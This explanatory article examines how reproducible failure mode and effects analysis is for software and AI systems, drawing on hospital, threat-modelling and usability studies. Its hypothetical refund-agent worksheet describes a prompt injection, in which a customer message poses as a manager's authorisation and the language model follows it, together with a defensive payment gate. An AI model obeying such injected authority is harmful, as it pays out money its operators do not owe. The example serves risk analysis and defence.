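# Reproducibility of failure mode and effects analysis for software and AI systems

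## What FMEA produces and what it means to reproduce it

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a procedure for working out how a system could fail, ideally before anyone relies on it. A team divides the system into parts or steps and lists the ways each could fail. For each of these failure modes, the team records its effects, possible causes and existing safeguards. The result is a table, usually with scores that help the team decide which failure modes to address first. Engineers use FMEA on hardware, factory processes, hospital procedures and software, and some now apply it to AI systems.

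The US military first described FMEA in 1949, in procedure MIL-P-1629, according to *Usability Challenges of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) within the V-Model* (Perreault, Gallegos and colleagues, 2024). *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) notes that Ford and Toyota were both using the method before 1977, the year in which some authors say Ford created it. A later military version, *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (Department of Defense, 1980), known as MIL-STD-1629A, contains unusually explicit definitions, but the department withdrew it in August 1998.

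The general international standard is now IEC 60812, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018). It is in its third edition, and IEC does not plan to change the text before the stability date of 2029. The car industry has its own handbook, which AIAG (2019), an American industry group, published with its German counterpart, the VDA. There seems to be no second edition. The most recent change to the standards came in June 2026, when SAE International marked its own automotive standard, *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), as "stabilized", with a text last revised in January 2021.

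### From the boundary to the worksheet

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an AI agent (a language model that can operate other software) to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether the claim qualifies and, if so, instructs a payment tool to issue the refund.

The team first sets the boundary, deciding whether the payment tool belongs to the system and whether to cover dishonest customers or only honest ones who write unclearly. IEC puts this under planning, together with the criteria for deciding which failures need treatment. Next the team divides the system into elements. The Department of Defense described two ways to do this. Analysts can list the physical items and ask how each might fail, usually working up from the smallest, or list the functions and ask how each output might go wrong, usually working down from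 the whole. The 1980 standard expressly excluded software, but the current IEC standard includes it.

For each element, the team then states a function, if possible with a performance standard. The later steps depend on this one because a failure mode is a way of not meeting the stated function. For example, a refund on day 40 counts as a failure only if someone has written down that refunds stop after 30 days.

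To name the failure modes, analysts can work from prompts. The Department of Defense told them to check every output against a short set of typical conditions, and most of these carry over to the refund agent without much strain:

- premature operation: it refunds before the goods come back;
- failure to operate at the prescribed time: it leaves a valid claim unanswered past the deadline;
- intermittent operation: it approves a claim on one run and refuses the identical claim on the next;
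- failure to stop: it repeats a payment instruction after a timeout and pays twice;
- degraded output: it refunds the wrong amount.

The team traces each failure mode to its local effect on the element itself, then to its final effect on the whole system or its users. It also looks for causes and notes existing controls. Under the 1980 standard, analysts were to treat each failure as the only one in the system, with exceptions for undetectable failures and back-up equipment. That assumption keeps the table manageable but leaves out many combinations of failures.

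The team then scores each row, commonly by rating severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the ratings to get a risk priority number (RPN). A high detection score means that the failure is hard to catch. The automotive handbook has replaced the RPN with tables that assign each row an action priority, as AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* explains. Finally, the team chooses actions, rescores the row to reflect their expected effect, and collects evidence that they work.

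One completed row for the refund agent could read as follows.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Element | Eligibility check |
| Function | Approve a refund only if the order belongs to this customer, is no more than 30 days old and has had no earlier refund |
| Failure mode | Approves a refund for an order that does not qualify |
| Local effect | The agent sends a payment instruction that it should not send |
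| Final effect | The shop pays out money it does not owe |
| Cause | The message contains a sentence posing as a manager's authorisation, and the language model follows it |
| Existing controls | Staff look through a sample of refunds each week |
| Severity, occurrence, detection | 6, 5, 7 (RPN 210) |
| Action | Make the payment tool check the customer, the date and earlier refunds for itself before it pays |

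The action in the last line is a gate outside the model, which the model cannot switch off. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends this kind of gate to protect against unsafe actions by agents. The gate would catch the error before the money leaves but would not make the eligibility check more accurate, so only the detection score should fall, perhaps from 7 to 2, which brings the RPN down to 60.

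### Mode, cause and effect

Suppose three analysts all think of the event in that row. As the failure mode, one enters "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in text that a model reads), another "approves a refund that does not qualify", and the third "financial loss". Their lists share no entry, even though they thought of the same event. Only the second analyst used the column as intended. Perreault and colleagues describe the failure mode as the unacceptable behaviour of an element, as distinct from whatever broke inside it. In their hardware example, a damaged component on a circuit board (the cause) stops the board from sending a signal (the failure mode). The monitoring software therefore does not start (the local effect), and the user never sees a warning (the final effect).

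The definitions help only partly, and failure modes are still easily confused with causes and effects. The Department of Defense defined a failure mode as "the manner by which a failure is observed", but added that it generally also describes "its impact on equipment operation", which is hard to distinguish from an effect. In a recent table for AI systems, Pan and colleagues list unsafe actions and unsound reasoning as failure modes, and both are things a system does. The same column includes data drift and "agent traps / adversarial environment", which read more like causes because they describe what happens around the system without specifying how it then misbehaves.

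Some of the confusion arises even among careful analysts, because an event's role depends on the level of analysis. Under the 1980 standard, analysts may treat a replaceable hardware module as a system in its own right, and the effects they find at its outputs become the module's failure modes one level up. In the refund agent, "follows an instruction in the customer's message" is a failure mode of the language model, a cause for the eligibility check, and a remote cause for the shop as a whole. Two analysts who start at different levels can both fill in the worksheet correctly and produce lists that look unrelated. The Department of Defense therefore wanted contractors to set the lowest level of analysis and record their other ground rules before they began.

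Failures that arise between elements are a further difficulty. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it. This leads to the wrong action, although no single component seems to have failed. An analyst could reasonably enter this failure under retrieval, the model or the technician, or could miss it by asking only how each element fails alone.

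### Agreeing, repeating and being right

Reproducibility is the degree to which different analysts, working separately on the same system, obtain the same result. Repeatability is the degree to which the same analyst or language model obtains the same result when repeating the analysis. An engineer with fixed habits may be highly repeatable and still produce a table that no colleague would have written. The literature sometimes conflates the two. Perreault and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Spreafico, Russo and Rizzi, which sorted the criticisms of FMEA in 220 papers and 109 patents. The largest group of criticisms, with 86 citations, includes both "lack of repeatability" and dependence of the results on the user, which is a complaint about reproducibility. The 86 citations also cover other criticisms, such as cost and delay, and do not measure how repeatable or reproducible FMEA is.

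Validity is the degree to which the listed failures and their scores match the failures that can and do occur. Completeness is a narrower measure, the share of possible failures that the list includes. A table for the refund agent with only the row above might be valid for that failure, but it would be badly incomplete.

Agreement guarantees neither of these. In 2009 two teams from two teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust separately analysed how staff prescribe, administer and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared their results with three years of the trust's incident reports. Of the 22 reports that met the study's criteria, 13 described kinds of failure that the teams had identified. Seven of the remaining nine concerned omitted doses, the most frequently reported failure,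 which neither team had listed. Because both teams had made the same mistake, comparing their tables could not have revealed it. The case shows that such shared gaps occur in practice, but it gives little evidence of how often, because 22 reports is a small number and staff do not report everything.

For AI systems, a complete list of failure modes may be impossible in principle. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) argue in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that developers may in general be unable to anticipate or observe every failure before release. They propose instead that the developer run the system on tasks drawn from its expected use, record the failures, and keep updating an upper bound on the probability that the next run will show a new kind of failure. Testing can stop when the bound falls below a threshold the developer has chosen.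 An FMEA provides no comparable bound, because its rows come from what analysts could imagine rather than from a sample of runs.

Anyone comparing FMEAs also has to decide when two failures count as the same. In Li and colleagues' proposal, a failure may count as new if it falls into a category not yet observed, if the fixes already in place would not deal with it, or if it is not similar enough to earlier ones. Once the refund agent's payment tool checks every order itself, a forged authorisation and a misread order date are one failure by the second test, because that check deals with both, but a taxonomy of causes would count them as two.

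### Where two analyses can agree

Two teams can reach "the same result" by agreeing on the map of the system (its boundary, elements and functions), the list of failure modes, the categories for those failure modes, the scores, or the recommended actions. Agreement on one of these is weak evidence of agreement on the next, and none of it is evidence that the teams are right. In the hospital study, both teams mapped the same main steps of care that a researcher recorded when she watched the wards. Shebl and colleagues counted this in the method's favour, but the missing doses were still missing.

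Differences early in the procedure affect the later steps. If one team leaves the payment tool outside the boundary, it may have no row for duplicate payments, and so no score to compare with the other team's. A study that reports close agreement on scores may therefore have measured it only on failures that everybody had already accepted or that the researchers supplied. Teams that differ in earlier steps can still agree on what to do. Two teams might describe the refund agent's failures in incompatible terms but both conclude that the payment tool should check orders itself. That could be enough for a shop that only wants to know what to build, but not for somebody who has to judge whether the teams looked for hazards properly, because the agreed action wouldn't show which failures either team had considered.

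That second reader is common. Perreault and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration refers to FMEA in its guidance on the usability of medical devices, and Shebl and colleagues note that the Joint Commission and other patient safety bodies have endorsed it. Under SAE International's standard, a supplier who departs from the prescribed method needs a documented reason and the customer's agreement, in anticipation of customer and third-party audits. Advanced AI could come under similar outside review. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) include FMEA among the techniques that developers could adapt. They outline a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with thresholds set in advance. They also point out that the European Union's code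 of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on its signatories to model systemic risks, though this is broader than asking for an FMEA.

A threshold of this kind works only if the result depends mainly on the system. If it depends heavily on who did the analysis, a developer can pass because its analysts thought of fewer failures, and two developers' tables are not comparable. Prescribing the procedure does not seem to be enough to prevent this. Perreault and colleagues recount a 1991 paper by McKinney, who examined hardware FMEAs from nine vendors whose contracts included MIL-STD-1629A. He looked for seven deficiencies, such as undefined causes and careless severity ratings, all of which the standard addressed. Every one had some of these deficiencies, and at least one had all seven.

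A developer searching for hazards benefits when a second team returns a different list, because the two lists together cover more hazards. But an auditor who sees only one team's table cannot tell what a second team would have added. The Department of Defense partly addressed this by requiring a list of the items left out of the analysis, with the reason for each. Readers can use that list to challenge deliberate exclusions, but it cannot cover failures that nobody on the team thought of.

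## Measuring agreement between two lists of failures

The two hospital teams that both failed to list omitted doses were taking part in an experiment to find out whether two groups would produce the same FMEA of the same process (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2009, *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*). Shebl (2010) later reproduced both worksheets in her doctoral thesis, *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, so readers can check how the researchers counted the overlap. The overlap figure depends partly on choices the researchers made after the groups had finished.

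### Two groups, one process

Both hospitals followed the same antibiotic guidelines. The researchers approached 70 members of staff and divided the 14 who agreed to take part into two groups of seven, according to when they could meet. Each group had at least one senior doctor, one pharmacist and one nurse, but the groups were only loosely matched. Group one had two consultant microbiologists, two pharmacists, a nurse, a risk manager and a laboratory manager. Group two had one respiratory consultant, four pharmacists and two nurses. Nobody in either group had taken part in an FMEA before.

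Each group met four times, for 90 minutes each. Shebl attended all eight meetings and shared the role of facilitator with her supervisor, Nick Barber. They gave both groups the same introduction and the same practice example, about getting to work in the morning. They also fixed the first step of the process (the decision to start vancomycin or gentamicin) and the last (the decision to stop or continue). Both groups agreed to leave out kidney patients and intensive care, where dosing differs. The groups listed failures they met in their daily practice and settled every entry by consensus. The slides for the first meeting are dated May 2007, so the groups probably met then and not in 2009, the year Shebl and colleagues gave in their later paper on validity.

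Because so much was held constant, the groups had little room to analyse different systems. Shebl and colleagues describe both process maps in terms of five main steps: starting one of the drugs, prescribing it, administering it, monitoring it, and stopping or continuing it. The thesis shows more variation. Group one drew eight main steps with 23 sub-steps, and group two drew ten with 29. Group one made laboratory analysis a separate step, while group two included pharmacy review twice. Shebl suggests this may be because one group had a laboratory manager and the other had four pharmacists.

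Each group then listed 50 failures. The researchers judged that 17 failures appeared on both lists, and the groups scored even those very differently.

### Three percentages from one result

Shebl and colleagues reported an overlap of 17%, which they calculated by dividing the 17 common failures by the 100 entries on the two lists. This figure is legitimate but awkward, because each common failure is counted twice in the 100 entries and only once in the 17, so two identical lists of 50 would have an overlap of 50%.

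The Jaccard index removes the double counting by dividing the number of items the two lists share by the number of distinct items across both. Here there are 50 + 50 − 17 = 83 distinct items, so the index is 17/83, or 20%. It ranges from 0% for lists with nothing in common to 100% for identical lists.

Another measure is the share of one group's failures that the other group also found, here 17/50, or 34%. A reader who saw "17%" in one article and "34%" in another could easily conclude that the second pair of teams had agreed twice as well, when both figures describe the same two worksheets.

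The 34% is the most useful of the three figures for an auditor who has only one team's table, because it means group one's table lacked 33 of group two's 50 failures. The Jaccard index is better for comparing studies because it treats both lists alike and gives one number even when they differ in length. The groups' lists of causes and recommendations did differ in length, so the share of one list found by the other group has two values, depending on whose list is the denominator.

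| What the groups listed | Group one | Group two | In common | Share of all entries | Jaccard index | Share of group one's list | Share of group two's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 50 | 17 | 17% | 20% | 34% | 34% |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 | 19% | 23% | 48% | 31% |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 | 14% | 16% | 35% | 23% |

Unequal lengths also limit how high the Jaccard index can be. If all 21 of group one's causes had appeared among group two's 32, the index would still have been only 66%. The shared causes were mostly general, such as lack of knowledge, lack of time and poor communication, which Shebl notes are common well beyond healthcare. It is not very surprising that both groups of hospital staff thought of them.

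Shebl concluded from these results that FMEA is not a reliable way to identify failures. That seems a strong conclusion to draw from one pair of groups and one process. It is also unclear how much of the disagreement came from differences between the groups, because nobody knows how closely group one would have reproduced its own list if it had started again. Shebl had hoped to have both groups repeat the scoring later, but their workload and a merger of the trust prevented it. Repeating the scoring would have tested the repeatability of the scores but not of the list.

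### Deciding when two entries are the same failure

All three percentages depend on the number 17, which someone had to decide on by reading the two lists side by side. Software usability researchers often face the same difficulty when they compare the problems that different evaluators find in one interface. Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008), in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, define matching as determining which descriptions are similar and which are not. They point out that most comparisons of evaluation methods rely on matching, yet usability researchers had paid it little attention.

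Where one group had written in more detail than the other, Shebl found direct comparison difficult and matched one entry from one group with two or more from the other. Her 17 common failures therefore consist of 18 entries from group one and 19 from group two. She does not report that a second person repeated the matching independently.

One of her matches shows how much judgement this takes. Group one listed "not checking culture and sensitivities" before treatment, a laboratory test that identifies the bacteria and the drugs that work on them. Group two listed "not sending sample for culture & sensitivities". Under a loose rule these are the same failure, because either way the doctor starts an antibiotic without knowing whether it suits the infection. Under a strict rule they are different, because one doctor ignores an existing result and the other never orders the test. A hospital would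 probably fix them differently, perhaps with an alert for the first and a change to the admission routine for the second.

A strict matcher might also reject the pairing of "not finding the doctor to write prescription" with a doctor's failure to write one. That would leave 15 common failures and a Jaccard index of 15/85, or 18%.

A loose matcher would count more shared failures than Shebl's 17. Both groups listed not following a treatment protocol, and both listed following the wrong one, in nearly the same words, but Shebl counts neither pair as a match. She does not explain why, though it may be because the groups entered them under different steps of the process. The groups also put one failure in different columns. Group one listed "not finding a phlebotomist" (a person who takes blood) as a failure, whereas group two listed a delay in taking blood and gave the lack of a phlebotomist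 as its cause. Adding these three pairs gives 20 shared failures and a Jaccard index of 20/80, or 25%.

| Matching rule | In common | Share of all entries | Jaccard index | Share of the other group's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15 | 15% | 18% | 30% |
| As Shebl matched them | 17 | 17% | 20% | 34% |
| Loose | 20 | 20% | 25% | 40% |

So two people could report 15% and 40% agreement from the same worksheets without either making an arithmetic mistake. Other people matching the failures would probably dispute further pairs.

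Measured agreement also depends on how detailed the entries are. Both groups listed the prescription of a wrong dose. Had group two entered "dose too high" and "dose too low" separately, a matcher who allowed only one match per entry would have matched one of them and counted the other as a disagreement. If group two had split all 50 of its entries like this, the Jaccard index would have fallen to 17/133, or 13%, although neither group had thought of anything new. Shebl's practice of matching one entry with several protects against this to some extent. It was needed because group two had entered the failure to write a prescription three times, once for each basis on which a doctor might choose the drug. Coarser descriptions raise agreement. If each entry recorded only the main step at which something went wrong, the two lists would agree completely.

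A stricter procedure for matching entries would help. In *Comparison of evaluation methods using structured usability problem reports*, Lavery, Cockton and Atkinson examined how researchers matched the usability problems that analysts had predicted with those that appeared when people used the software. They found that existing approaches lacked rigour or generality and proposed, among other things, reporting problems in a fixed structure. An FMEA worksheet already has such a structure, with separate columns for mode, cause and effect, so researchers could publish a matching rule before they see the lists. For example, two entries could match if they concern the same element and the same departure from its function, whatever the cause. Two people could then apply the rule separately and report how often they agreed. The phlebotomist entries suggest that matching would still require some judgement,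 because such a rule works only when both groups use the columns in the same way.

Hornbæk is more sceptical in another article on usability evaluation, which does not assume that a correct matching exists and treats matching as a way of making sense of the problems. This approach suits a team that wants to merge two lists, since arguing over whether two entries are the same may teach the team something about the system. It is less helpful to anyone who wants to publish a percentage, because they still have to pick a matching rule. It is probably fairest to report the result under both a strict rule and a loose one.

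### Why Cohen's kappa does not suit open lists

None of the percentages takes account of luck. Two groups that each drew 50 failures at random from a limited stock would share some of them anyway. When two people classify the same fixed items, researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

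A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Applying this to two FMEAs requires treating every possible failure as an item that each group either listed or did not list. In the hospital experiment, the two groups' lists had 17 failures in common, and each group listed another 33 that the other did not. Failures that neither group listed also count as agreement, but nobody knows how many there are.

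If N stands for the total number of possible failures, then N − 83 of them appear on neither list. The observed agreement is the 17 plus those N − 83, divided by N, which comes to (N − 66)/N. Each group listed 50 of the N failures and left out N − 50, so the agreement expected by chance is (50/N)² + ((N − 50)/N)². Putting both into the formula and simplifying gives:

kappa = (17N − 2500) / (50 × (N − 50))

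| Failures that exist (N) | Failures on neither list | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | −0.32 |
| 147 | 64 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 117 | 0.12 |
| 300 | 217 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 917 | 0.31 |

Every row uses the same two lists and changes only the guess about how many failures both groups missed, yet kappa goes from worse than chance to moderately better than chance. A researcher could raise kappa by drawing the boundary of the system more widely or defining failures more finely, because either would add failures that appear on neither list. As N grows without limit, the correction for chance stops having any effect, and kappa approaches 0.34, the share of each list that the other group also found.

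Kappa does work when everyone judges the same items, because the calculation then has no unknown quantity. *Frameworks for classifying UI problems*, an article by the user research consultancy MeasuringU, describes an experiment in which ten usability experts each sorted the same interface problems into a hierarchy of categories. By the usual guidelines for kappa, agreement was almost perfect at the top two levels, substantial at the next three and only fair at the sixth and most detailed. This shows that detail affects classification as well as matching. Nine of the experts later sorted the problems again under ten general principles of interface design, and kappa was 0.325.

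Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement corrected for chance, but it works with any number of analysts, even if some of them skip some items. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also account for the size of a disagreement, so that ratings of 5 and 6 count as closer than ratings of 5 and 10. If five analysts each assigned most of the rows in an FMEA to categories in a taxonomy, alpha would be a sensible choice.

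The intraclass correlation measures agreement between numerical scores by estimating how much of their variation comes from real differences between the failures, rather than from differences between the scorers and random error. It has two main versions, one for consistency and one for absolute agreement, and a study should state which it used. If one analyst rates every failure exactly two points higher than another, the consistency version is perfect, because both put the failures in the same order with the same gaps, but the absolute agreement version is lower.

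Researchers could make kappa usable by showing both groups the combined list of 83 failures and asking them to mark each one as credible or not. The result would be useful, but it would measure whether the groups agree on which failures are credible rather than whether they find the same ones. Group one might well accept a listed failure that it had not thought of in six hours of meetings.

### Estimating how many failures neither group listed

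The overlap between two lists can also help estimate the unknown total number of failures. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then catching a second batch and seeing what proportion is marked. Two independent searches for failures provide the same kind of information, and an estimate based on their overlap is called a capture-recapture estimate.

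In the hospital experiment group two found 17 of the 50 failures on group one's list, or 34%. If group one's list is a fair sample of all the failures that exist, then group two should have found about 34% of those too. It found 50 in total, so the number that exist should be about 50/0.34. Written generally, the estimate is the length of one list times the length of the other, divided by the number in common:

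50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

Together the groups found 83 failures, which is 56% of 147. About 64 would remain on neither list.

Kappa was zero at this same total of 147 because the estimate assumes that the groups searched independently, and therefore that their lists overlap exactly as much as expected by chance. Kappa calculated from a total estimated this way is zero for any two lists.

Even if its assumptions hold, the estimate is rough. Chapman's version of the formula, which statisticians prefer for small samples, gives about 144 failures, with a 95% interval from roughly 100 to 185. The estimate also depends on how failures are matched. The original formula gives 167 failures with the strict rule's 15 matches and 125 with the loose rule's 20. Missed matches therefore inflate the estimated number of undiscovered failures.

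The method also requires both groups to search the same unchanging set of failures. Shebl and Barber partly ensured this by fixing the first and last steps. This would be harder with an AI system that the developer updates between analyses, because some failures might disappear and others arise.

Independence is more doubtful. The groups met separately, but they worked under the same guidelines, had the same facilitators and heard the same introduction. Anything that leads both groups to the same failures increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Differences in expertise can make the estimate too high. If a laboratory manager steers one group towards the laboratory while four pharmacists steer the other towards prescriptions, the lists overlap less than independent ones would.

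Finally, the simple formula assumes that all failures are equally easy to think of, which is surely false. Suppose that 200 failures exist. Half are obvious, and each group has a 40% chance of listing each one. The other half are obscure, and the chance is 10%. On average, each group would list 50 failures, 40 obvious and 10 obscure, and the two lists would share 17, 16 obvious and one obscure. These counts match the hospital's, so the formula would again estimate 147 failures, although the true total is 200 and the two groups together have found only 42% of them.

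Failures that neither group could have thought of are a bigger problem, because they don't affect either list or the estimate, however many there are. Omitted doses may have been one such failure, and the instruction to list failures from daily practice probably favoured familiar ones in both groups. Colleagues in one organisation tend to learn from the same incidents, so shared blind spots seem likely to lower the estimate more than other errors raise it. If so, 147 is closer to a minimum than to a best guess, and the groups probably found less than 56% of the failures that exist.

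## Experiments in which separate analysts examined the same system

The hospital experiment compared one pair of groups on one hospital process. There seems to be no similar experiment in which separate teams used FMEA to list the failure modes of the same program or AI system and a researcher compared the lists. The evidence on software comes from experiments with different designs. In some, the analysts looked for security threats or usability problems rather than failure modes. In others, they used FMEA, but either both teams started from the same list or only one group applied the method to each system.

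### Ten teams looking for threats in one system

The nearest experiment to software FMEA concerns threat modelling, in which analysts work out how an attacker could misuse a system. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science using Microsoft's technique, STRIDE. The procedure resembles FMEA. A team draws a diagram of the software's processes, data stores, data flows and outside users, then checks each element against up to six categories of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorised access). A catalogue of 12 "threat trees" suggests concrete threats in each category, and the team writes up those that apply.

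In the main part of the study, 41 students in ten teams of three to five analysed the same system, which a newspaper publisher would use to produce and sell digital editions. They had about 50 pages of documentation, three 2.5-hour lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish the work at home. All had taken courses in software requirements, software design and basic security, but none had practical experience with STRIDE. Each team could cover the whole system or only the part that concerned the publisher's staff or its customers.

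Two of the researchers decided which threats in the catalogue applied, then checked every report against that list. A team had to give only one example of each kind of threat, wherever in the system it occurred, so almost every team had close to 60 threats to find, whichever part it had chosen. The table below lists the teams in each row in the same order in both columns.

| Part of the system chosen | Elements in each team's diagram | Applicable threats each team found |
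|---|---|---|
| Staff side (four teams) | 11, 10, 13, 10 | 18, 13, 16, 8 |
| Customer side (three teams) | 10, 10, 7 | 15, 38, 53 |
| Whole system (three teams) | 26, 23, 23 | 15, 22, 13 |

On average the teams found 36% of the applicable threats, but individual teams ranged from 13% to 96%, and half found a quarter or less. The differences were largest on the customer side, where the team with the smallest diagram found the most threats. The researchers judged all ten diagrams correct, and teams that chose the same part drew diagrams of similar size. As in the hospital, the teams seem to have agreed much more on how to map the system than on what could go wrong in it.

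Scandariato and colleagues compared each team's list with the researchers' list, not with the other teams' lists, but their counts still limit how much any two teams could have overlapped. Even if all 15 threats on the shortest customer-side list were also among the 53 on the longest, the Jaccard index for those two teams would be 15/53, or 28%. The same calculation for all 45 pairs of teams gives an average maximum of about 60%. The real overlap was probably well below that, because two teams with equally long lists may have listed different threats. If two teams each picked 15 of the 60 threats at random, they would share about four, which gives an index of 14%.

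The only evidence about the overlap is indirect. The researchers looked for threats that the teams tended to forget in the two categories with the most omissions, information disclosure and denial of service. They noticed none that recurred, and thought the number of possible threats had overwhelmed the teams. If no omissions recurred, the teams mostly left out different threats, whereas the two hospital groups shared at least one serious gap. But this was an impression rather than a count, and it can be only partly right, because an average of 39 threats were missing from each report. A typical threat must therefore have been absent from more than six of the ten reports.

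The two researchers agreed much more closely when they judged threats that somebody had already written down. They independently assessed 260 reported threats and differed on fewer than 4%. Agreement was easier because they had settled beforehand which threats in the catalogue applied. Even so, the result suggests that the main difficulty was finding threats rather than recognising correct ones.

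In the following year, four more teams, with 16 students in all, analysed a version of the system to which they had added login and access controls. They found 31% of the applicable threats, although they spent about 74 hours per team, compared with 25 in the earlier years. The low share was therefore not limited to the first two classes or to a system without such controls, but it might still be limited to students.

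### Two FMEA teams with the same list of risks

*The consistency analysis of failure mode and effect analysis (FMEA)* (Subriadi and Najwa, 2020) studied FMEA itself at a government ministry in Indonesia that had never assessed its IT risks. Two teams of three each included an IT practitioner, a coordinator and either a section chief or a senior employee. The teams were probably not fully separate, because one researcher seems to have coordinated both. Both teams scored the same register of 37 IT risks, so the experiment can't show whether they would have identified the same risks independently.

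The teams' RPNs had a correlation of 0.848. Subriadi and Najwa describe this as very high but also conclude that FMEA is inconsistent. Both descriptions are defensible. The two sets of scores generally rose and fell together, which is what correlation measures, but one team rated three risks "very high" and the other rated seven that way. For one risk the severity scores were 7 and 1, and for two others the detection scores were 10 and 1. A ministry able to treat only its very high risks would have made different plans depending on which team it asked.

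The researchers then revised the method by dropping the detection score, shortening the scales from ten points to five, and defining severity separately for effects on services, media attention and regulation. The correlation rose to 0.937, and both teams gave the highest possible score to the same risk, a network failure. The increase is limited evidence for the revised method because the same teams were assessing the same ministry a second time, and Subriadi and Najwa acknowledge that the teams may have remembered their earlier answers. The researchers also changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. The teams had differed most on detection, and dropping that score removed the disagreement from the RPN without resolving it. They may still have held opposite views about how easily staff would notice a failure.

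The design followed a 2011 study by Oldenhof and colleagues, in which different teams applied FMEA to the same chemical analysis procedure. According to Subriadi and Najwa, Oldenhof and colleagues also found FMEA inconsistent and recommended putting at least two experts on each team to balance out individual differences. In an earlier paper, *The consistency of using failure mode effect analysis (FMEA) on risk assessment* (2018), Subriadi, Najwa and colleagues reported inconsistent results for IT risks at an Indonesian commercial bank. These studies provide evidence about FMEA as organisations use it, but little about where the rows in an FMEA table come from.

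### The evaluator effect in usability testing

Usability researchers have studied the same difficulty far more thoroughly. They use the term "evaluator effect" to describe how people who evaluate the same interface with the same method find markedly different problems. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (1998), Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyse videos of the same four test sessions. Of the 93 problems the evaluators found in total, 20% were found by all four and 46% were each found by only one.

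These percentages are hard to compare with the hospital's because they describe four lists rather than two, but they do narrow down the overlap between an average pair of evaluators. Two or three evaluators must have found each of the remaining 34% of the problems. If exactly two found each one, the Jaccard index for a typical pair was about 36%. If three did, it was about 48%. Either figure is roughly twice the hospital groups' 20%, although the two research teams will not have matched entries by the same rule.

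Some of this gap is unsurprising, because the evaluators had all watched the same users struggle with the same screens, whereas people who carry out an FMEA usually have to imagine the failure. The large differences between the four evaluators' lists are more striking, because all four worked from identical recordings.

Experienced professionals had similar difficulty. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) gave 19 of them video recordings of test sessions with five users. Nine of the professionals analysed sessions led by a moderator, and each reported on average 33% of the problems that the nine reported between them, so on average each problem appeared on three of the nine lists. This 33% is not comparable with the 34% of each hospital group's failures that the other group also found. The comparable hospital figure is 60%, since each group reported 50 of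 the 83 failures on the combined list. That share would almost certainly have fallen if seven more groups had added failures to the list.

The most useful result for FMEA comes from *The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2001), a review of eleven studies covering three common usability evaluation methods. In a cognitive walkthrough, the evaluator goes through a task step by step and asks whether a user would know what to do. In a heuristic evaluation, the evaluator checks the interface against general principles of good design. In a thinking-aloud study, the evaluator watches users who describe their thoughts as they work. With all three methods, evaluators of the same system found substantially different problems. This was true of both novices and experienced evaluators, and of severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. The usability studies therefore give no support to the idea that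 each group in the hospital studies missed only the other's trivial entries.

FMEA most resembles walkthroughs and heuristic evaluations, in which the evaluator inspects a design and predicts problems without watching anyone use it. FMEA teams might be expected to agree more than usability evaluators, because they use a worksheet to consider every element in turn, while an evaluator may follow whatever catches the eye. FMEA is also normally done in groups, so one member can fill another's gaps. But an FMEA has to cover rare failures that no team member has seen, and in software many of these aren't visible when they happen. The hospital groups had both the worksheet and the group discussion, and their lists still overlapped less than those of the four people watching videos. The usability studies therefore give good reason to expect FMEA teams to disagree, but they can't be used to predict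 how much.

### Why analysts differ

Inexperience may explain the disagreement, and it is difficult to rule out for FMEA. The hospital groups were carrying out their first FMEA, the ministry had never assessed its IT risks, and the STRIDE teams were students. None of these experiments compared experienced FMEA teams with new ones. If FMEA resembles usability evaluation, however, experience will at best reduce the disagreement, since experienced usability evaluators also disagree substantially.

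More training in the procedure may not help much either. The STRIDE students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who have at most two hours, according to a Microsoft employee whom Scandariato and colleagues quote. The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how many threats they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them (rank correlation 0.81), perhaps because they had a better idea of how much there was to look for. The sample was only ten teams, but the result suggests that a team's confidence in its list is a poor guide to the list's completeness.

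McKinney's 1991 review of nine hardware vendors showed that a contractual standard does not guarantee that people follow the procedure. The review assessed how closely each vendor had followed the standard, not whether two vendors would produce the same analysis. The result is still relevant because vendors who depart from a shared procedure in different ways lose much of the uniformity it could have provided.

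Scandariato and colleagues found no link across the ten STRIDE teams between hours spent and the number of correct threats found. Time therefore seems to matter less than one might expect, but ten teams are too few to rule out a modest effect, and all of them spent a good deal of time.

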